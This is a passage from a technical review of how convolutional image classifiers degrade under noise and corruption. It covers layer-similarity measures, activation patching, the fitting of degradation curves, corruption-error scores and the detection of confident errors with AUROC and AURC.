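The measures distinguished layers moderately well. For the 14 layers of five ResNet-14 networks, Ding and colleagues compared the distances with the accuracy of probes trained on two other image datasets. The rank correlations were 0.49 and 0.36 for Procrustes distance and 0.51 and 0.37 for CKA.

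The researchers also tested BERT, which is a language model and so serves only as a comparison here. They deleted a layer's principal components, the independent directions along which its activations vary, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds. CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, when probe accuracy was 70%. CKA shows the same weakness in the two-neuron example.

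The hardest test on images used 100 ResNet-14 networks that Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images (mean 90.2%, standard deviation 0.2 points) but varied more on corrupted ones. The researchers tested whether distances between the networks' activations on clean images predicted differences in accuracy under each of 19 corruptions. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the 14 layers.

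| Corruption | Procrustes distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.171 | 0.161 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| Motion blur | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Fog | −0.029 | −0.039 |
| Contrast | −0.225 | −0.145 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.060 | 0.057 |

These correlations are close to zero, so the distances were practically useless for predicting which networks would cope with a corruption. This undermines the idea that a network will be robust because its clean activations resemble those of a robust one. But the test compares different networks on clean images, rather than clean and stressed runs of the same network, so it gives no reason to doubt that the CKA distance between clean and noisy activations grows as accuracy falls.

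Ding and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be low partly because accuracy varied too little between the networks. In a language test where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, the same two measures reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.46.

### Similar embeddings, wrong answers

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* studies models that predict named concepts before the class, and compares clean and stressed runs of the same network. Its image encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16, is a transformer, so the results serve only as a comparison for convolutional networks. The encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers from which the later stages compute the concept scores and the class.

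At the highest severity, the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted ImageNet embeddings averaged 0.72 and was at least 0.59 for each of the ten corruptions. Yet the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of images, depending on which of three concept models was used. Accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%.

The study says that the embedding's direction is largely preserved and that the main change is in the concept scores, but a cosine of 0.59 implies a relative error of at least 81%. The most active of thousands of concepts can also change easily when many have similar scores, so the figure for that change is not comparable with a cosine. A fairer test compares the concept models with a linear probe, which has no concept stage, on the same embeddings. The table uses the study's accuracies at medium severity, averaged over the ten corruptions. CUB is a dataset of bird species.

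| Classifier | ImageNet, clean → corrupted | Loss | CUB, clean → corrupted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% → 56.7% | 23.0 | 81.4% → 59.1% | 22.3 |
| DCBM (concepts from image crops) | 69.8% → 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8% → 35.1% | 40.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% → 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1% → 39.7% | 35.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% → 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7% → 50.8% | 26.9 |

On ImageNet, the probe lost about as much accuracy as the concept models, so most of the damage was already in the embedding, despite its fairly high cosine similarity. On CUB, the concept models lost 5 to 18 points more than the probe, which suggests that the concept stage added to the damage.

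The same cosine can also accompany very different losses in accuracy. With DCBM, one severity of structured pixel dropout, which blanks out pixels in a regular grid, gave a cosine of 0.81 on ImageNet and cut accuracy from 70% to 46%. On CIFAR-10, a different severity gave the same cosine but cut accuracy from 95% to 23%. This may be because CIFAR-10 embeddings lie closer together, so the same angle covers more of the distance between two images. Dividing the angle by the distance between images would test this.

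DCBM's concept scores show that an error measured against total size can be misleading. A softmax over 2,048 concepts makes the scores nearly equal, at about 0.0005 each. Across clean images, a concept's score typically varies by only about 0.00001, or 2% of its value. The final layer uses scores divided by this spread, so a 2% change matters a great deal. In one photograph of a cockatoo, pixel dropout lowered the leading concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058, or from 4.4 to 1.6 standard deviations above its mean, and the model predicted an egret. A monitor that tracked only the overall size or the entropy (evenness) of the scores would have missed such changes, because both measures hardly moved even at the highest severity.

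### Putting clean activations back

All of these measures are correlational. A layer may show a large error that later layers ignore, and only an intervention can tell whether the error causes the wrong output. The standard intervention, activation patching, comes mostly from research on language models. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it under stress and record the output.
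3. Repeat the stressed run, but replace some activations with their saved clean values.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards its clean value.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, expresses the result as a share of the original loss:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{restored}-\text{stressed}}{\text{clean}-\text{stressed}}$$

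Suppose the correct class leads by 4 in the clean run, trails by 1 under stress, and leads by 3 after the replacement. The recovery is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 80%. The ratio becomes unstable when the stress barely changes the output, because the denominator is close to zero.

In a plain convolutional network, replacing a whole layer's output with its values from the clean run is uninformative if the stress affects only the input. Every later layer receives exactly what it received in the clean run, so recovery is 100% whichever layer is replaced. The test is informative if it replaces only some channels or positions, or if the stress also acts on later layers. In the earlier example of 50 layers that each add an independent 1% error at a gain of 1, restoring layer 25 would lower the final error from 7.1% to 5%.

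The direction of the replacement also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that placing clean values in a stressed run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the output, while placing stressed values in a clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it. For example, if a max-pooling window contains two values of 5 and a fault sets both to zero, restoring either one brings the maximum back to 5, so each is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because setting just one of them to zero in a clean run leaves the maximum at 5.

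*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that clean values may also be incompatible with the stressed activations around them, and it recommends control experiments that replace unrelated activations. For a convolutional layer, a natural control is to restore the clean values of an equal number of randomly chosen channels.

Few published studies apply this test to convolutional networks under stress. The clearest is by Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*. They used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a network when added to almost any image. They ranked the first layer's filters by the sum of their absolute weights, which limits how much each filter can enlarge a perturbation, and removed the noise from the outputs of the half with the largest sums. The last column gives the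 recovery these accuracies imply.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Half of first layer restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% | 96% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% | 96% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% | 95% |

Noise in half of the first layer's filters thus caused nearly all of the lost accuracy. It is unclear from these figures whether the ranking picked the right half, because they include no comparison with a random half.

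*DeepCorrect* (2017) used a similar approach for ordinary image distortions. It ranked AlexNet's filters by how urgently they needed correction and tested correcting 10% to 90% of the filters in a layer. In the first layer, the filters most susceptible to blur mainly detected patterns of particular frequencies and orientations and mostly ignored colour. Those most susceptible to Gaussian noise also included detectors of coloured blobs. A list of fragile filters made for one disturbance may therefore not suit another.

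Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, restored activations in a region of the image instead of in a set of filters. They studied misleading visual cues, such as the background behind a bird, and made a second version of each image without the cue. They then copied activations from the cue-free run into the original run, one layer at a time, only at the positions the cue had occupied. In a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs, copying stopped removing the cue's influence at a median of 61% of the network's depth, and between 54% and 69% in half of the cases.

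Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's original position. In about 85% of the image pairs, this share fell before the replacement stopped working. During that interval, much of the difference lay elsewhere, but correcting the original position still changed the output. A map of where activations differ can therefore be a poor guide to where a correction would work. The exact depths may not apply to noise or hardware faults, because a background covers much of the image and has a meaning the network has learned to use.

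## How to measure a degradation curve

A degradation curve shows where accuracy starts to fall as stress rises, how steeply it falls, and how much internal error has built up by then. The measured curve depends heavily on which stress levels and images are used, and some common summaries give a sudden collapse the same score as a gradual decline.

### The procedure

1. Choose one stressor and measure its strength in a meaningful unit, such as the standard deviation of the noise. Keep everything else fixed, including the number format and the software.
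2. Run a few widely spaced levels to find where accuracy bends. Then choose 20 to 30 levels that start at zero, end near chance accuracy and lie closest together around the bend.
3. Choose a set of labelled images that the network did not train on, and use the same set at every level. Check that the labels stay valid under stress, since cropping, for example, can remove the object.
4. Draw one noise pattern for each image and multiply it by the stress level, so that only the strength changes from level to level. In software, this means reusing the random seed.
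5. Save the predicted class, all the class scores, and $E_l$ at an early, a middle and a late layer. If the aim is to compare layers, also save a measure that allows for their different scales.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with at least ten new sets of noise patterns.
7. Plot accuracy, flip rate, average confidence and $E_l$ against the stress level, with a 95% interval at each point.

Measuring at level zero checks the setup, because the flip rate and $E_l$ should both be exactly zero there. Any other value means that the software itself changes the computation. For noise injected throughout a network, Tarawneh's rule that the midpoint lies near $1.45/G$ gives a first guess at the range of levels to test.

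*A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (Swingler, 2022) uses a fine scale of this kind, with 30 levels for each of 14 degradations. Swingler chose the step sizes by experiment so that accuracy would approach zero by the last level, and resized the images before degrading them because resizing afterwards would have altered the degradation. But the 590 test images came from the networks' training data, and ResNet-50 had classified all of them correctly. New photographs would probably have smaller margins, so accuracy on them might start to fall earlier.

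Reusing the same images at each level makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose accuracy on $N = 10{,}000$ images drops from 90% to 89% because $H = 180$ predictions go from right to wrong and $R = 80$ go from wrong to right. The standard error of the change is about $\sqrt{H+R}/N$, or 0.16 percentage points, which gives a loss of 1.0 ± 0.3 points at 95% confidence. With a fresh set of 10,000 images at each level, the interval would be about ±0.85 points, nearly as large as the loss.

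Ten noise draws on each of 1,000 images provide less information than one draw on each of 10,000, because an image that is fragile under one draw tends to be fragile under the others. The confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole images with replacement, keeping each image's results from all levels and draws together. Recalculating the curve for about 1,000 such resamples gives a range of results, and the middle 95% form the interval. It covers only the network tested, so a claim about an architecture also requires several separately trained networks.

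### Onset, midpoint and slope

Accuracy curves often have the shape of a reversed S, which Borras and colleagues describe with a logistic function:

$$a(\sigma) = a_{\min} + \frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{1+e^{(\sigma-\mu)/s}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stress level, $a_{\max}$ is the accuracy under little or no stress, and $a_{\min}$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is $1/K$ for $K$ equally common classes. The midpoint is $\mu$, and a smaller width $s$ makes the curve steeper. *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same function for random bit flips, with the flip probability as the stress level.

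If $p$ is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains, the formula becomes a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{\sigma-\mu}{s}, \qquad p = \frac{a-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

The table applies this to invented data for a ten-class network with a clean accuracy of 90%.

| Noise level | Measured accuracy | $p$ | $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | – | 89.6% |
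| 0.1 | 89% | 0.988 | – | 88.6% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 0.925 | −2.51 | 84.9% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 0.825 | −1.55 | 73.7% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.525 | −0.10 | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.225 | 1.24 | 27.4% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0.063 | 2.71 | 15.5% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 0.013 | – | 11.6% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0 | – | 10.4% |

A least-squares line through the five middle points has a slope of 13.2, so $s$ is 1/13.2, or 0.076. The line crosses zero at 0.403, which is the midpoint of the curve. Accuracy falls fastest there, at a rate of $(a_{\max}-a_{\min})/4s$, or about 26 percentage points per 0.1 of noise.

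Onset has no standard definition. One option is the stress level at which the network has lost 5% of its above-chance accuracy, which is $\mu - 2.94s$ on the logistic curve. In the example, this is a noise level of 0.18, where accuracy is 86%.

The straight-line method is easy to do by hand, but it gives too much weight to the ends of the curve. A one-point error in accuracy shifts the logarithm almost five times as much at a noise level of 0.6 as at 0.4. Borras and colleagues instead fit the logistic function directly and weight each point by its uncertainty. This also gives an error estimate for the midpoint, unlike picking the measured level closest to halfway.

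*On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) applied this fit to networks trained on CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise added after every layer. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 had almost the same clean accuracy, 87.7% and 87.0%, but their midpoints were 0.154 and 0.495. The small LeNet-5 reached only 75% on clean images, yet its midpoint of 0.286 was higher than VGG-11's. Wang and colleagues think ResNet-18's shortcuts explain its tolerance. Larger activations could also explain it, because the noise had a fixed absolute strength.

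A fitted midpoint can be meaningless even when its estimated error is tiny. One rounding scheme left VGG-11 at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, before any noise was added, but the fit still returned a midpoint of 0.013 with an error of 0.0%. When Borras and colleagues applied multiplicative noise to single layers, accuracy never approached chance, so they compared the remaining accuracy instead of the midpoint.

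Each curve should also come from one fixed network. When Wang and colleagues trained a new LeNet-5 at each noise level, the midpoint rose from 0.286 to 2.59. The higher value measures how much noise the architecture can be trained to tolerate, because each point on the curve came from a different network.

A network's midpoint under one stressor says little about its midpoint under another. Swingler reports how much degradation brought accuracy down to 50%:

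| Degradation | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels replaced with random colours | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Small black boxes drawn on the image | 90 | 224 | 176 |
| Passes of a 5 × 5 blur | 4 | 2 | 5 |

EfficientNet-B0 tolerated twice as much pixel noise as ResNet-50 but only half as many passes of blur.

### Areas and corruption-error scores

The area under the curve, divided by the width of the stress range, is the average accuracy over that range. It requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but it does not reveal the shape either. Both of these invented networks average 50%:

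| Noise level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Sudden collapse | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

They also have the same midpoint, 0.4. At a noise level of 0.3 the second network is much better, and at 0.5 it is useless. The area also depends on the range of noise levels tested. If the test continued to 1.6 with both networks at chance, the average accuracy would drop to 30%.

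ImageNet-C's corruption error is a similar average, taken over five severity levels and divided by the result for a reference network. For corruption $c$, with $e_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$ and $e_0$ the error rate on clean images,

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} e_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} e^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}} \qquad\quad \text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (e_{s,c}-e_0)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (e^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}-e^{\text{ref}}_0)}$$

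Researchers usually multiply these scores by 100 and average them over all corruptions, which gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE. If the five severities were the noise levels from 0.2 to 0.6 in the table above, the two invented networks would have identical corruption errors.

The two scores can rank networks very differently. In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) found this for five convolutional networks that diagnose disease in photographs of mango leaves. They applied 19 corruptions at five levels and used ResNet-101 as the reference. LCNN is a small network designed for this task.

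| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 0.5% | 48.9 | 134.7 |
| VGG-16 | 0.6% | 63.4 | 175.2 |
| Xception | 2.1% | 94.5 | 260.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 31.9% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.9% | 105.3 | 135.9 |

ResNet-101, the reference network, ranks fourth by mCE but first by relative mCE because its high clean error left less accuracy for corruption to remove. Relative scores also become extreme when corruption barely raises the reference network's error. For brightness changes, Xception's relative score was 870, although its ordinary score was only 124. Together these scores imply that the changes raised ResNet-101's error by about 5 percentage points, to 37%, and Xception's by about 44 points, to 46%.

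The ResNets' curves were also flatter than those of VGG-16 and Xception under many corruptions, but for most corruptions they started lower, so a gentle slope is not an advantage by itself. De Andrade and colleagues corrupted all 4,000 images in the dataset, most of which the networks had seen in training, so the scores may not hold for new leaves.

Dividing by a small clean error also distorts results in *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), which tested 26 networks that count people in photographs, 18 of them convolutional, under 23 corruptions at three levels. The most damaging corruption blurred the distant part of the scene, with blur widths of 5%, 10% and 15% of the typical spacing between heads. It raised the average counting error by 18% at the lowest level and 182% at the highest, and the overall average implies about 97% at the middle level. The curve appears to have a late onset, since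 the first step did little damage and the next two added about 80 points each.

Most of that rise comes from one of the four datasets. Averaged over the three levels, the error rose by 320% on that dataset and by 22% to 29% on the others. The median network's clean error there was about 8 people, compared with 63 on another dataset, so the same number of miscounted people produces a much larger percentage increase. Plotting the absolute error for each dataset separately avoids the problem.

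### Severity levels are not equal steps

Severity levels 1 to 5 only rank the settings of one corruption, so a curve plotted against them has a misleading horizontal axis. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how strong each level is. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies 59 degradations to 5,000 photographs to test object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image. Nineteen follow ImageNet-C, 24 come from research on image quality, and 16 imitate camera or system faults.

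Three metrics were used to compare each degraded image with the original. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures pixel error in decibels. A higher value means a smaller error, and a drop of 6 decibels means the typical pixel error has roughly doubled. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. LPIPS compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the two images. The table gives the average PSNR for some of the degradations.

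| Degradation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C version | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality version | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Colour saturation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
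| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

JPEG compression at level 5 changes the pixels less than Gaussian noise at level 1. Level 3 of one version of Gaussian blur is about as strong as level 1 of the other. For elastic distortion, levels 1 and 2 change the pixels more than levels 3 to 5.

These measurements can also reveal faults in the test software. Becker and colleagues record a PSNR of 50 for images with practically no change, and five of the image-quality degradations had that value at every level. A contrast adjustment had a PSNR of about 0.9 at levels 1, 2 and 4, but 37 and 31 at levels 3 and 5. A PSNR of 0.9 means a typical pixel error of 90% of the full brightness range, so a software fault seems more likely than a real contrast change.

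No single measure puts all corruptions on a common scale. Fog at level 1 and Gaussian noise at level 4 have similar PSNRs (13.9 and 13.1), but the fog does about four times as much damage by SSIM (a loss of 0.163 against 0.042), while the noise does almost three times as much by LPIPS (0.595 against 0.206). Becker and colleagues therefore use the measures to describe a degradation's strength, not to predict how hard it will be for a network.

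The simulated camera and system faults included abrupt failures that the standard corruptions represent poorly. Becker and colleagues also observe that detectors can stay fairly stable up to level 5 and then deteriorate sharply under stronger degradation. These results concern object detection, mostly with YOLOv10, so classifiers may fail at different stress levels.

Some apparent jumps in performance occur only because the level numbers don't match the actual size of the change. For a fault in the camera's gamma correction, which adjusts brightness, PSNR is 14.5 at level 1, 29.8 at level 2 and 16.6 at level 3. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, so performance plotted against the level number could fall, recover and fall again even if it declined steadily as the change grew. Plotting performance against the measured size of the change would remove this effect.

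In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) replace fixed corruption levels with a continuous scale. They choose settings at random and estimate how much visual information each image has lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Measuring each image separately matters because the same setting can have opposite effects on different images. Brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph but easier in a dark one. They fit a smooth, steadily falling curve to accuracy and calculate the area under it.

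On this scale, ImageNet-C's five levels cover only 33% to 59% of the range, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, almost all the images have lost at least half of their visual information. This limited coverage can change which network looks better. Of two ResNet-50s trained on differently styled images, one was more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the other had the larger area under the curve over the full range. The method forces the curve to fall steadily, which would hide any real recovery, so the plot should also show the raw points.

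*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* sets its corruption levels using PSNR and SSIM, and chooses the strongest level so that accuracy falls clearly but stays above chance. Once accuracy reaches chance, further stress cannot lower it, and accuracy no longer differs between corruptions.

### Smooth averages and sudden failures

A smooth accuracy curve can consist entirely of sudden failures, because each prediction is either right or wrong. Suppose the prediction for each image goes from right to wrong at some threshold stress level and stays wrong. Accuracy at any stress level is then the share of images whose thresholds are above it, and the slope of the curve reflects only how widely the thresholds vary.

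The table assumes normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 0.5 and two different standard deviations.

| Stress level | Accuracy, spread 0.05 | Accuracy, spread 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 31% |

The network with the narrow spread of thresholds seems to collapse and the one with the wider spread seems to degrade gracefully, but each image fails equally abruptly in both. A logistic fit also measures this spread. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, their mean is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is about $1.81s$, or 0.14 in the worked example.

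This also explains why area and midpoint often agree. If accuracy falls to zero within the tested range, the area under the curve equals the average threshold, regardless of how widely the thresholds are spread.

Testing the same images under repeated noise draws shows how well the account fits a real network. Suppose accuracy is 69% at some stress level. If each image has a fixed threshold, the network classifies 69% of the images correctly in every draw and the rest in none. If all images are equally fragile, it classifies each one correctly in about 69% of the draws. Real networks probably lie between these extremes. The difference matters to someone who uses the network on a few similar images, because averaging over several noisy runs would help only in the second case.

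In Hasan and Peng's crowd-counting results, a minority of cases accounted for much of the average increase in error. In the least crowded quarter of one dataset, corruption raised the error by a mean of 3.8 people and a median of 0.3. In the most crowded quarter, the mean rise was 34.4 and the median 8.2. All 23 average curves rose with severity, although Hasan and Peng note that individual images and models may not follow this pattern. Their results fit the threshold account but don't prove it, because a count, unlike a predicted class, can change gradually.

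### Reading output and internal curves together

Plotting the internal error $E_l$ below accuracy and flip rate, on the same stress axis, shows how large the error grows before the network's predictions change. The median margin is worth plotting too, because it often shows whether the error is moving the scores towards a flip.

| Output curves | Internal curves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
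| Accuracy, flip rate and margins stay flat | $E_l$ rises in early layers but stays low in late ones | Later layers remove most of the error. |
| Accuracy, flip rate and margins stay flat | $E_l$ rises up to the last hidden layer | The error is masked and lies mostly in directions that the output layer ignores. |
| Accuracy and flip rate stay flat, but margins shrink | $E_l$ rises in every layer | The error is masked for now, but more stress will probably cause flips. |
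| Accuracy stays flat, but the flip rate rises | $E_l$ rises | The error already changes predictions, and gains and losses cancel out. |
| Accuracy falls | $E_l$ stays low | A small error points in a harmful direction, or $E_l$ misses the relevant change. |

In DCBM, a transformer-based concept model, accuracy collapsed while the overall size of the scores hardly changed. A low internal error curve is therefore reassuring only if the same measure has already risen in cases of known damage.

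Errors can also cancel within a single output. A crowd counter that misses ten people and counts ten lampposts as people reports the correct total. Hasan and Peng found that, in four networks that also mark each person's position, added objects reduced the accuracy of the positions more than that of the totals.

Accuracy and prediction consistency (100% minus the flip rate) can rank networks differently, so neither curve can replace the other. Shen and colleagues found that, under Gaussian noise, a vision transformer had a larger area under its accuracy curve than ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, but a smaller area under its consistency curve.

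Calculating $E_l$ only for images whose predicted class has not changed measures masked error directly. Averaging margins over this group can mislead, because the images with the smallest margins tend to flip first and drop out. Suppose three images have margins of 1, 4 and 8, an average of 4.3, and stress reduces each by 1.5. The first prediction flips, and the other two images have margins of 2.5 and 6.5. Their average is 4.5, so the average margin appears to have grown even though every margin shrank. Following the same images through all stress levels, and counting the margin as negative once the original class loses its lead, avoids this error.

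The onsets of the different curves show the range of noise levels in which error stays hidden. Suppose $E_l$ in a late layer reaches 10% at a noise level of 0.05, the flip rate reaches 1% at 0.12, and accuracy has fallen by one point at 0.18. Between 0.05 and 0.12, nearly all of the internal error is masked. Between 0.12 and 0.18, predictions are changing, but measured accuracy barely falls.

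## Confident wrong answers and how to detect them

Measuring a degradation curve requires labelled images, which are rarely available once a network is in use. The usual substitute is the network's confidence. A program accepts the confident predictions and sends the rest to a person. This works only if stress lowers confidence on the images that the network gets wrong, but stress often doesn't have this effect.

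### How stress produces confident errors

Softmax confidence depends only on how far the leading class score is ahead of the others, and stress can put the wrong class far ahead. Larger activations widen the lead. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, tripling every pixel value triples every class score, and so the gaps between them. A network that had mistaken a cat for a dog would become more confident in the mistake, although the brighter image contains no new evidence for a dog.

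Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, inverted up to 500 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell sharply, but the network's confidence stayed close to 100%.

A milder disturbance can have the same effect if it makes an image look like a typical image from another class. In one example from Bungert and colleagues, brightening a photograph of a malignant skin lesion made the skin look lighter and smoother, as it usually does in photographs of benign lesions. The network classified the lesion as benign, and the confidence score did not reveal the error.

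### Calibration and failure detection

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Detecting failures instead requires lower confidence on wrong predictions than on right ones. A network that classifies 80% of images correctly and assigns 80% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. If a network assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, a threshold of 98.5% catches all its errors even though it is badly calibrated.

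The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

Methods that improve calibration can make failure detection worse. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this in several convolutional networks. One such method, label smoothing, trains a network towards targets slightly below 100%. With label smoothing, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 90% to 81% in a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Another method, focal loss, cut the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7% but left that chance almost unchanged, at about 85%. Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods lower confidence on all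 images, including easy ones, and so erase information about which images are difficult.

Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant chosen on labelled images, is less disruptive. It is guaranteed to preserve how softmax confidence ranks predictions only when there are two classes, although Kalita and Singh write that it does not change the ranking. For example, if one image's top class scores 4 above a single rival, with all other classes far behind, and another image's top class scores 8 above each of nine rivals, their confidences are 98.2% and 99.7%. Dividing the scores by 2 changes these to 88.1% and 85.8%, which reverses their order. Such reversals had little effect in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, where temperature scaling changed the ranking measure by less than two percentage points.

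### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

That ranking measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance.

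When a program accepts only the most confident predictions, the risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, against coverage, the share of predictions accepted. The table ranks six invented predictions by confidence.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage if this is the last one accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 1/6 | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 2/6 | 0% |
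| 95% | Wrong | 3/6 | 33% |
| 90% | Right | 4/6 | 25% |
| 70% | Right | 5/6 | 20% |
| 60% | Wrong | 6/6 | 33% |

Pairing each of the four correct predictions with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct prediction has higher confidence in six of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the six risks, 18.6%. If the two wrong predictions had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be 8.9%, the lowest possible value for a network that gets two of six images wrong.

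AUROC does not measure how many errors a network makes, so a change that adds errors can raise it if the new errors are easy to detect. AURC depends on both the number of errors and how well the confidence score ranks them. For this reason, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC as the main measure of silent failures. A lower AURC alone does not show whether the network or its confidence score improved.

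Even a high AUROC can leave many errors undetected. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network was overconfident on 1,000 held-out images, with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%, but its AUROC on the 10,000 test images was still 0.923. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident test predictions removed 425 of the 708 errors. The other 283 remained among the 9,000 accepted predictions, an error rate of 3.1%.

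To choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, Gogulapati used 1,000 separate labelled images and set a limit of 5% on the risk. The best threshold for one confidence score accepted 846 of these images with 15 errors, a risk of 1.8%. After allowing for chance and for the many thresholds tried, the true risk was at most 4.0%. With only 250 labelled images, the uncertainty was larger, and coverage on the test set fell from 85% to 71%. The guarantee covers only new images from the same source as the labelled ones, so it does not apply under stress if the threshold was set on clean images.

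### Softmax confidence under shift

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to softmax confidence, but have often tested them only on clean images or on images of unfamiliar objects. Jaeger and colleagues compared them under a wider range of conditions, including the 15 standard corruptions at five levels, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. They used six groups of image datasets and usually averaged results over five training runs.

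The table gives the AURC of some of the scores for convolutional networks. Dropout averaging runs the network 50 times with random neurons switched off and averages the softmax outputs. ConfidNet is an add-on network that learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. DeVries and Taylor's method trains the classifier to also output a confidence value. The largest class score is taken before softmax. The wildlife photographs come from camera traps.

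| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Wildlife, clean | Wildlife, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.56% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 28.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Softmax with dropout averaging | 0.52% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 26.9% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| ConfidNet | 0.53% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 29.0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 0.52% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 32.7% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
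| Largest class score | 0.64% | 9.4% | 8.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% | 8.8% |

No alternative beat the softmax scores across the full range of conditions, though some did better in individual comparisons. ConfidNet, for instance, was slightly better than plain softmax on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but more than twice as bad on wildlife images. The largest class score did well mainly on images from unrelated datasets.

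Corruption increased the AURC of plain softmax on CIFAR-10 by a factor of more than 16. Part of that rise comes from lower accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the confidence ranking itself got worse. The rise still means that softmax confidence left far more silent failures under stress, even though it was the best simple option.

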